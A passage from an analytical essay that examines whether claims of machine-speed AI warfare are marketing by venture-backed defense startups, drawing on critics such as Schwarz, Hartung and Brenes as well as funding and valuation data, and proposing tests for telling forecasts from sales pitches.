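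Companies can supply data and judgment because they work within stable institutions. A ride-hailing firm has standard maps, enforceable contracts and millions of similar trips to learn from. In war the enemy hides, lies and changes its methods, and even people on the same side disagree about their goals. Lindsay also points out that machine learning works best when the task doesn't change quickly, so if AI did speed up war, it would undermine one of the conditions it needs. He therefore expected AI to work best in the parts of an army that most resemble an office, and expected armies to need more people to support it.

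Much of Lindsay's theory has held up. Sankar told Bloomberg that targeting is "actually a very bureaucratic, large-scale doctrinal process", which is almost exactly where the theory says AI should succeed. Minab was a data failure, caused by two government databases that weren't connected. Stanley said militaries no longer have to add people to add operations, but also reported that the number of Maven users had quadrupled. Lindsay also expected enemies to attack the data that AI depends on, and Iran fired drones and missiles at commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

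Lindsay was too pessimistic about how much data a war can produce. By late 2024, one Ukrainian organization had collected about two million hours of drone video, which developers can use to train the next version of their software. He also described the AI of 2023 as narrow prediction and treated anything more general as science fiction, a view that is now outdated. Today's models can read an unfamiliar intelligence report, compare it with a photograph and explain a contradiction between them, so they can do some of the work he assigned to people. His argument is strongest on deciding what a war is for, which the models can't do.

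Whether "always ten years away" is accurate also depends on which kind of speed you mean. Targeting has become much faster, in Ukraine since 2022 and in Iran with Maven, though outsiders cannot verify by how much. Adaptation has also become faster, and the evidence for that is better because each side can see the other's failures.

The speed of single engagements has changed much less. In May 2023, a Patriot battery, a system from the 1980s, shot down a Kinzhal missile over Kyiv. Russia had advertised the Kinzhal as a hypersonic weapon that no defense could stop. The typical new threat, a propeller-driven drone, is far slower than the missiles that automatic defenses were built for. The number of attacks has grown, however, and Russia has sometimes launched more than 800 drones and decoys in a night.

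Procurement has sped up for products that already exist. Stanley says his office has cut the time to award some flexible contracts from years to as little as 45 days, and the Army bought Merops interceptors in eight days. The big weapons programs are as slow as ever. The war in Ukraine itself has now lasted longer than the First World War.

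## Is the speed argument marketing?

Much of the public evidence about fast weapons comes from people who sell them. Outsiders can't check how much time Maven saves or how often Anduril's software fails, so they have to decide how far to trust executives' claims. Several critics think these claims deserve very little trust because the speed argument is marketing.

People who call the speed argument marketing make three separate charges. The mildest is that its proponents profit if others believe them. A harsher one is that they exaggerate. The most ambitious is that they create the demand they predict by repeating their claims, because officials who keep hearing that war will run at machine speed will buy weapons for that kind of war.

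In *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex*, Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, describes how technology companies, venture capital and private equity profit from Pentagon contracts worth billions, some of them classified. William Hartung, who studies the arms industry, and the historian Michael Brenes also accuse the industry of exaggeration. In 2024 they published a New Republic article titled "A.I. won't transform war. It'll only make venture capitalists richer." They also wrote *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* that year for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favors military restraint.

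Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, makes all three charges, the third in most detail. In *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (2025), Schwarz argues that venture capital has changed both how the military buys weapons and how it imagines war.

One of these charges can be true while another is false. A company can profit from saying something true, and a general with no shares can exaggerate. The charges of exaggeration and self-fulfilling demand are also in tension, because if talk of machine-speed war leads every major military to build for it, the prediction will have come true, though for a bad reason.

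### How a venture fund makes money

Schwarz starts with the venture capital fund, whose managers collect money from pension funds, insurers and rich individuals, invest it in startups, and try to pay it back with large gains within about ten years. They keep a yearly fee of 2 to 3 percent, plus 20 to 30 percent of the gains. Most of the startups disappoint. According to a trade-press figure that Schwarz cites, 6 percent of deals produce 60 percent of the returns.

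Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 startups and wants to triple its money, to $300 million. Six of the startups have to bring in $180 million, thirty times what the fund put into them. The other 94 together bring in $120 million, not much more than they cost. If the fund wants five times its money, the six winners have to return fifty times. Such a fund therefore needs companies that could become enormous, and a startup that might become a solid supplier of army radios is not very interesting to it.

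Defense makes this harder, because selling a startup to one of the prime contractors rarely pays enough. Schwarz quotes an investor's estimate that such a sale normally fetches a multiple of one or two, compared with ten or fifteen for a software company. The contractors' own shares trade at low multiples, and their share prices fall if they pay higher multiples for another company. To be one of the six winners, a defense startup therefore has to grow big enough to go public, which only about 1 percent of startups manage. That requires large government orders before the fund's ten years run out.

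It also needs to survive until then. Startups raise money in rounds, 12 to 18 months apart by Schwarz's account, and at each round the company is supposed to be worth more than at the last. But most Pentagon contracts took 18 to 24 months to finalize, according to Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff, who helped build the Defense Innovation Unit. They wrote that no chief executive with a funding round coming up could wait "for the earth to circle the sun twice". (Shah now runs a venture firm.)

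If a company starts negotiating with the Pentagon on the day it closes a funding round, this is how many more rounds it has to raise before it gets the contract:

| Time between rounds | Contract takes 18 months | Contract takes 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | One | One, with another due as the contract arrives |
| 18 months | None, but one is due as the contract arrives | One |
| 24 months | None | None, but one is due as the contract arrives |

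With funding rounds 12 to 18 months apart, the company nearly always has to raise money at least once before it has a contract. In a later essay for the website Tech Policy Press, *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War*, Schwarz (2026) puts rounds 18 to 24 months apart. On that schedule, a lucky company could get its contract first.

Her conclusion still holds after the change, because negotiations rarely start as soon as the money arrives. If the company first spends nine months building a prototype to show the Pentagon, the contract comes 27 to 33 months after the round, and the company has to raise money again on every schedule in the table. By then it can show investors the prototype and perhaps a small research contract. The rest of its value depends on what investors believe about future orders, so it has a strong reason to tell them that the Pentagon will soon have no choice but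 to buy.

### What a faster contract is worth to an investor

Suppose a startup spends $5 million a month, and its contract takes 24 months instead of 6. The extra 18 months cost $90 million. If the company raises that money by selling a fifth of itself to new investors, an early fund that owned 20 percent would then own 16 percent. If the company later goes public at a $5 billion valuation, the delay would have cost the fund $200 million.

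The fund gains from faster contracts regardless of what China does, how fast missiles fly, or whether the next war is fast, slow or never happens. This is the hardest of the critics' claims about profit to dispute, and the investors don't really dispute it.

Financial interest explains the demand for faster procurement much better than the demand for fewer limits on autonomy. A safety review that delayed a weapon by a year would cost investors money, as slow procurement does, but nobody outside the Pentagon knows how long the reviews take. Investors also don't all gain from looser rules. A fund that owned a company making software to help people check targets would benefit from a rule that required more checking.

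### How much money is involved

Venture investors put $27.2 billion into defense technology in 2024 and $49.1 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook figures in Ruitenberg's (2026) *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025*. The pace rose again in 2026, to roughly $75 billion in the first nine months. PitchBook counted $19.8 billion in the first quarter. Osmonbekov reports a record $37.9 billion in the third quarter, 117.5 percent more than in the second, which implies about $17.4 billion for the second quarter.

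The record came mostly from larger deals. The number of deals barely changed, from 262 in the first quarter to 269 in the third, while the average deal grew from about $76 million to $141 million.

These totals also include a lot of money for companies that don't make weapons. PitchBook counts "dual-use" firms, whose technology has both civilian and military uses, even when most of their customers are civilian. CB Insights, which also counts dual-use firms but classifies them differently, put the 2025 total at $17.9 billion, little more than a third of PitchBook's. Hartung and Brenes found an even wider spread in press estimates from a few years earlier, from about $6 billion a year to $33 billion for 2022 alone. Anyone who wants to show that defense startups are booming, or that they are taking over the Pentagon, can choose the larger figure.

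Valuations have risen faster than the money coming in. Shield AI's valuation rose from $2.7 billion in 2024 to $12.7 billion by the summer of 2026 and $28.8 billion in its November deal. Anduril, at $61 billion, is valued at about 14 times the revenue it expects this year, while investors have usually valued the big established contractors at one or two times revenue. At a multiple of two, Anduril would need sales of about $30 billion a year to justify its valuation, seven times what it expects to sell in 2026. Selling a few more drones for exercises wouldn't produce that much growth, so the company needs the Pentagon to change what it buys, a change its investors have already priced in.

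Some of the industry's leading figures think defense startups are overvalued. Garfinkle (2026), in *The defense tech boom has become a bubble*, reports that Schimpf saw "a bit of a bubble" and warned that a high valuation raises expectations of what a company can deliver. Trae Stephens of Anduril and Founders Fund described startups that could spend millions of dollars a month without a production contract while investors were too excited to care. He also called the prices of mid-stage defense startups "completely disconnected from reality" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Defense tech VC hit a record $37.9 billion last quarter*).

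These statements make the two men only somewhat more believable. Anduril competes with those startups for engineers and capital, and a fund looking for companies to invest in would benefit from lower prices. Neither man said that Anduril itself was overpriced.

Investors outside Anduril said similar things in Detroit in November. Aidan Madigan-Curtis of the venture firm Eclipse complained of "tourist investors" who care less about what a company can do than about who invested in it last time. Mina Faltas, who runs Washington Harbour Partners, was reminded of the last big venture boom, in 2021. Their complaints fit Schwarz's account of valuation quite well. If investors are copying each other, a good story told to one of them can raise a company's valuation several times over before any soldier has used its product.

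### The stories that support the price

In Schwarz's account, the stories come in two main kinds. In one, AI will inevitably decide future wars, so the only choice is whether to have it first. She draws on the scholar Mark Howard's idea that venture investors "manufacture" a gap between what customers have and what they think they need, which one of the investors' companies can then fill. Calling a technology inevitable creates this gap efficiently because it makes whatever the customer already owns look obsolete.

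The others are about crisis, which in defense usually means a war with China, along with the complaint that bureaucrats and old contractors have left the country unprepared. Brandon Tseng of Shield AI wrote in 2021 that China was Netflix and the US military was Blockbuster. The final report of a national commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt chaired while he was investing in military technology, mentions China 604 times. Luckey has spoken of giving the United States "the ability to swiftly win any war we are forced to enter".

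An early investor in a defense-technology company can sell at a profit while a war over Taiwan is still only plausible, and keeps the money if the war never comes. A general, for example, has to live with the weapons if the prediction was wrong. This difference doesn't prove bad faith, since people who sell earthquake insurance also make most of their money in years without earthquakes.

Schwarz is less convincing when she judges the stories themselves. She calls the startups' promises "wildly exaggerated" but also says that in most cases nobody can yet know whether they are true, so "unproven" would be more accurate. She admits that some of the claims may come true, that defense might benefit from faster processes, and that some autonomy may well give an advantage in combat. Luckey's promise about winning any war swiftly does deserve to be called wildly exaggerated, given what happened in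 Iran.

Hartung and Brenes try to show exaggeration through historical examples, which is a better method. In the Vietnam War, the Pentagon scattered sensors through the jungle to find enemy troops for its bombers to attack. The Viet Cong and North Vietnamese responded with decoys, including fake bridges. After the 1991 Gulf War, contractors and officials claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target. Government auditors found that the coalition had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target it destroyed. In both cases the technology was useful, but it did much less than its supporters had promised.

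The critics' record on Ukraine is mixed. They cite a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that most small drones from American startups performed badly there. The drones were expensive, glitchy and hard to repair, so Ukrainians turned to Chinese ones. This was an important finding that the companies had not publicized. But Hartung and Brenes also wrote in 2024 that Ukraine relied on missiles, artillery and armored vehicles more than on new technology. By early 2025, analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London attributed 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed to small drones. Most of those drones were cheap and flown by people, so the startups can't claim much credit for them, but the critics had underestimated how much drones would matter.

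### Lobbyists, lawsuits and former officials

Companies and investors also lobby the government directly. Andreessen Horowitz spent about $1 million on lobbying in 2023, which Schwarz presents as part of a relentless campaign. That amount is small by Washington standards, and Lockheed Martin spent more than ten times as much that year.

Hiring former officials probably matters more than the lobbying budget. Schwarz and the Quincy brief both draw on a 2023 New York Times investigation that found more than 50 former Pentagon officials working for or advising venture firms. Officers who join a contractor face limits on lobbying their old offices. Hartung and Brenes write that a loophole exempts those who join a venture firm that invests in contractors from these limits and from the rules on reporting what they do. A retired general at such a firm could call a former deputy about the need for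 faster drone purchases, and the public might never learn of the call or of the firm's stake in a drone company.

Elected officials and executives also move between government and the defense-technology industry. Mike Gallagher, a Republican who had led the House committee on competition with China, joined Palantir after leaving Congress in 2024. In 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives, including Palantir's Shyam Sankar, as Reserve officers, though none had any particular military training.

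Startups can have innocent reasons for hiring former officials. The Pentagon is hard to understand from outside, and a young company needs somebody who knows which office writes requirements for radios. The former officials may also sincerely believe the speed argument and have joined the startup because of it. But officials who hope for such a job have a reason to be friendly to startups while still in government, and rules about lobbying after they leave can't remove that incentive. Hartung and Brenes recommend closing the loophole and making startups disclose who funds them. Both are good ideas even if the speed argument is correct.

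The lawsuits are harder to see as simple influence. In 2016 Palantir sued the Army over its plan to have an intelligence system built from scratch. Schwarz describes this as disrupting defense "by force of law". But Palantir won because the judge found that the Army had broken the law by not properly considering commercial products. Palantir told investors in 2020 that the victory was transforming federal procurement and had greatly enlarged its market.

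### What a motive does to a claim

A company's claim is less informative when the company profits from people believing it, but the claim may still be true. The flu is dangerous, for example, even though vaccine makers profit when people fear it.

A weapons executive's warning about the speed of war is weaker evidence than the same warning from an independent analyst. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that most fights in the next big war will be too fast for human approval. If a seller of autonomous weapons would say so 95 percent of the time when it was true and 90 percent of the time when it was false, hearing the seller say it should raise your estimate only to about 51 percent. If an independent analyst would say so 80 percent of the time when it was true and 20 percent of the time when it was false, hearing the analyst say it should raise your estimate to 80 percent. These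 numbers are invented, but they show why it would be a mistake to treat the executive's warning as strong evidence for the claim or as evidence against it.

Many people who own no shares in defense companies also think procurement is too slow. The Government Accountability Office finds that big weapons programs are slow and getting slower. In 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates set up a task force to get mine-resistant trucks to Iraq because the normal process was too slow for a war already under way. General John Hyten, then the second-highest officer in the military, complained in 2021, weeks before retiring, that the Pentagon was still far too bureaucratic and slow. Some officers may be thinking of a later job in industry, but GAO's auditors would gain nothing from a false finding.

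Claims about combat at machine speed have less independent support. Auditors have studied how long programs take, not how long a crew has to react, so an advocate who cites GAO in support of fewer human approvals is using evidence about a different question. Scholars with no commercial stake, such as Jon Lindsay, doubt the broad version of the claim.

Another reply is that the companies risk their own money. Anduril pays to develop its weapons before anyone orders them, so it loses money if it has misjudged what the military needs. That is better than asking taxpayers to fund every mistake. Rebellion Defense, a startup that Schmidt backed, raised $150 million from venture investors and reached a valuation of $1 billion two years after its founding. In 2023 it failed to win the battlefield software contract on which it had bet its future. Its chief executive resigned, and the investors bore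 the losses. Hartung and Brenes call this a cautionary tale, because the government might feel obliged to rescue a startup that did hold big contracts. That could happen, but nobody asked taxpayers for money in the case they describe, and cost-plus contracts have a worse record.

Private spending is much stronger evidence of what investors believe the Pentagon will buy than of how fast wars will be. An investor who expects the government to buy drones has reason to fund them even if the drones are useless.

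Anduril also shows some signs of believing its own argument. Schwarz mentions in a note that a team there used the slogan "China 27", meaning that it would disregard any weapon that couldn't be ready for a war with China by 2027. A purely cynical company would have little reason to ignore products it might sell in 2030. The date comes from American officials, who have said that Xi Jinping told his army to be able to invade Taiwan by then. An order to be able to invade doesn't mean he plans to, so Anduril could be sincere about the threat of war and still be wrong.

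Schimpf has said that Anduril doesn't need procurement reform to succeed. If that is right, the company's support for reform looks less selfish, and reform might even hurt it. Anduril can wait two years for a contract and its small competitors can't, so a slow Pentagon protects it from them. But Schimpf's other request, for larger production contracts, would help Anduril a great deal. Anduril's investors also own stakes in many smaller startups that need the reform.

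Opponents of the speed argument have interests too. The five largest contractors together receive well over $100 billion a year from the Pentagon and employ people in many congressional districts, so they have a strong reason to say that new weapons need long and careful development, though Lockheed Martin and RTX are hedging by running their own venture funds. Hartung and Brenes work for or with institutions that want a smaller military role in the world, and Schwarz belongs to a group of academics that campaigns for limits on robot weapons. This work doesn't make anyone rich, but a scholar who had argued for years that military AI is mostly hype would find it awkward to discover that it works. The critics' claims need the same checking as the companies'.

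### Did investors teach the Pentagon to want speed?

In a 2024 speech at an event organized by Andreessen Horowitz, Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, said that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars", as long as nobody broke the law or the Constitution. "Move fast and break things" was once Facebook's motto, and Marc Andreessen sits on the company's board. Schwarz takes the line as a sign that the Pentagon has begun to adopt Silicon Valley's view of it.

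The American military wanted speed long before venture-backed defense companies began promoting it. In October 1969 General William Westmoreland, the Army's chief of staff, predicted that on future battlefields sensors and computers would find, track and target the enemy "almost instantaneously". In the 1970s John Boyd, a retired Air Force colonel, began teaching that the side that observes, decides and acts faster leaves its opponent confused and always reacting to something that has already changed. The Marine Corps adopted much of this as doctrine in a 1989 manual that described speed as a weapon and defined tempo as speed sustained over time. By about 2000, Air Force generals wanted to hit moving targets less than ten minutes after finding them.

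Investors therefore didn't invent the wish for speed in combat, but they seem to have had more effect on how the military talks about buying things. Boyd's tempo is a way to beat an enemy commander and has no bearing on whether to sign a contract before the tests are finished. Schwarz finds the newer attitude in a 2022 Pentagon guide to prototyping, which recommends that programs "fail fast, fail cheap". Schwarz also traces "10x", a venture capitalist's term for a product ten times better than its rivals, into an American infantry experiment and Britain's plan for an army "10x more lethal". A tenfold improvement means something for a search engine, but it isn't clear what anyone would measure to confirm one in an army.

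A speaker's use of industry language is weak evidence that the industry shaped policy, especially when the speaker is being polite to the hosts. Changes in the rules are stronger evidence, but they are mixed. The Pentagon has spent billions of dollars through "other transaction" agreements, which avoid most contracting rules and suit startups well. Schwarz lists them among the accommodations to venture capital and notes that they receive less oversight. But NASA first got the power to use them in 1958, and the Pentagon's research agency got it in 1989, so the startups' influence shows in how much more the Pentagon now uses it.

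Hicks gave the investors little on autonomy. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which Hicks signed, kept the senior reviews for autonomous weapons, though Hicks could have dropped them. So in Hicks's time the industry's influence was much clearer on purchasing than on human control. Hegseth has since gone further on both, and has put Luckey in joint charge of a study of future warfare, which is a more direct kind of influence than a slogan in a speech.

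### Can the prediction create its own demand?

A modest version of the third charge is fairly plausible. Officials who expect machine-speed war set aside money for it. Startups then form to win the money, hire former officials, and produce more papers about machine-speed war. Chinese planners read the papers and budgets and order fast weapons too, and the Americans cite those orders as proof they were right. None of this requires anyone to lie. The public ends up paying for a future it never chose, which Schwarz, adopting Howard's term, calls a *fait accompli*.

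It is hard to tell this loop from an ordinary response to events. If talk drove demand, spending should rise with the talk, even in years without fighting. If events drove it, spending should follow wars, which seems to fit the record since 2022 better. Investors were slow to respond to the invasion of Ukraine, but they put money in after two years of video showing drones destroying tanks, and investment sped up in the year of the war with Iran. Although the talk didn't cause the drone attacks on Kyiv, it surely helped turn a general interest in drones into orders for particular companies.

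Schwarz goes further in her 2026 essay. She argues that once companies and investors depend on conflict for their returns, they need it to continue, so venture capital may itself be making the world less stable. She presents this as something that "we should at least consider". She is right that some investors gain from fighting, since startups test weapons in Ukraine and a record of combat use raises their value. But a company can also make money for decades from preparing for a war that never comes, as the makers of nuclear missiles have done. To show that investors make war more likely, Schwarz would need a case in which a government took a more dangerous course because of them, and her essay doesn't contain one. The more realistic worry is probably about fast weapons themselves. If the sales pitch leads two rivals to automate their counterattacks, the risk of a flash war rises even if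 every company involved wants peace.

### Telling a forecast from a sales pitch

It is possible to judge statements about fast war without reading anyone's mind. Three tests do most of the work.

The easiest test of a speed argument is whether it gives a date and a claim that can be checked. In the same 1969 speech, Westmoreland said that no more than ten years should separate the Army from the automated battlefield, and by 1979 everyone could see that he was badly wrong. Hartung and Brenes also made a checkable prediction when they wrote that producing large numbers of Replicator's weapons within 18 months "strains credulity", and they turned out to be right.

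Another useful question is whether the speaker has published results, including the bad ones. A video of a drone hitting a truck proves that it happened once. A buyer needs to know how many times the company tried, in what weather, against what jamming, and how often a person had to take over. Companies have a fair reason to keep some of this secret, since an enemy would want it too. But a company could let an independent office run the tests and publish a summary, or at least show the details to Congress.

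The last test is whether the speaker's conclusions ever work against selling the speaker's product. Someone reasoning about war should sometimes conclude that the answer is more artillery shells, a competitor's drone, or no purchase at all. Schimpf offered a minor example by telling Congress that startups could already get research money easily.

Intellectual property is a good place to apply this test because speed and profit conflict there. If the military must update its weapons every week, it should want the right to modify the software itself or hire someone else to. Yet Sankar and others have argued that the Pentagon should ask for fewer such rights. They have a reason, since a company that has to hand over its code may not spend its own money writing it. But as Schwarz points out, a military that depends on software it can't change is at the mercy of the supplier. An advocate who put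 adaptation first would at least propose a remedy, such as a guarantee that others may repair the software if the maker is slow.

Tyler Sweatt's warning at the Detroit forum that a failure to act now would become "existential in the near future" fails every test. Sweatt's company, Second Front, helps software get onto defense networks, and PitchBook values it at $1.2 billion. The warning has no date, and it isn't clear what would count as acting or what would cease to exist. If nothing terrible has happened by 2030, Sweatt can say that the Pentagon acted in time or that the danger is still ahead. There are no results to disclose, and the remedy is to buy more of the kind of product that Second Front sells. The warning may still be true, but it isn't a good reason to change a budget.

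On the same stage, though, Sweatt predicted that defense startups would merge in "a tranche of deals" within six months, which anyone can check in May 2027. Sweatt also said that the surge in investment would take a while to reach troops, which a salesman would not choose to say. The tests apply to individual statements because the same person can make good and bad ones in a single interview.

Gary Steele's forecast is easier to test. He expects Shield AI's unmanned fighter, X-BAT, to go "from conception to first flight" in less than two years. A first flight is public and hard to fake. Steele didn't say when conception was, so the company could later claim a later start date. But Shield AI unveiled the aircraft in October 2025, so conception can't have been later than that, and the forecast will be wrong if X-BAT hasn't flown by the end of October 2027.

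The forecast about disclosure was perhaps half right. A buyer can learn very little about reliability from one flight. But Shield AI announced in October 2026 that its software had followed directions from an F-22 pilot and flown several unmanned aircraft as a team, both of which are harder than taking off. To judge the software, a buyer would also want to know how many attempts failed.

Steele also earns a little credit on the last test for attributing the speed to the absence of a pilot, which is not an argument for procurement reform. If the jet flies on time, Shield AI will have shown that it can build an aircraft quickly. The Pentagon would still need separate evidence that the jet's fights will be too fast for a person to approve its shots.
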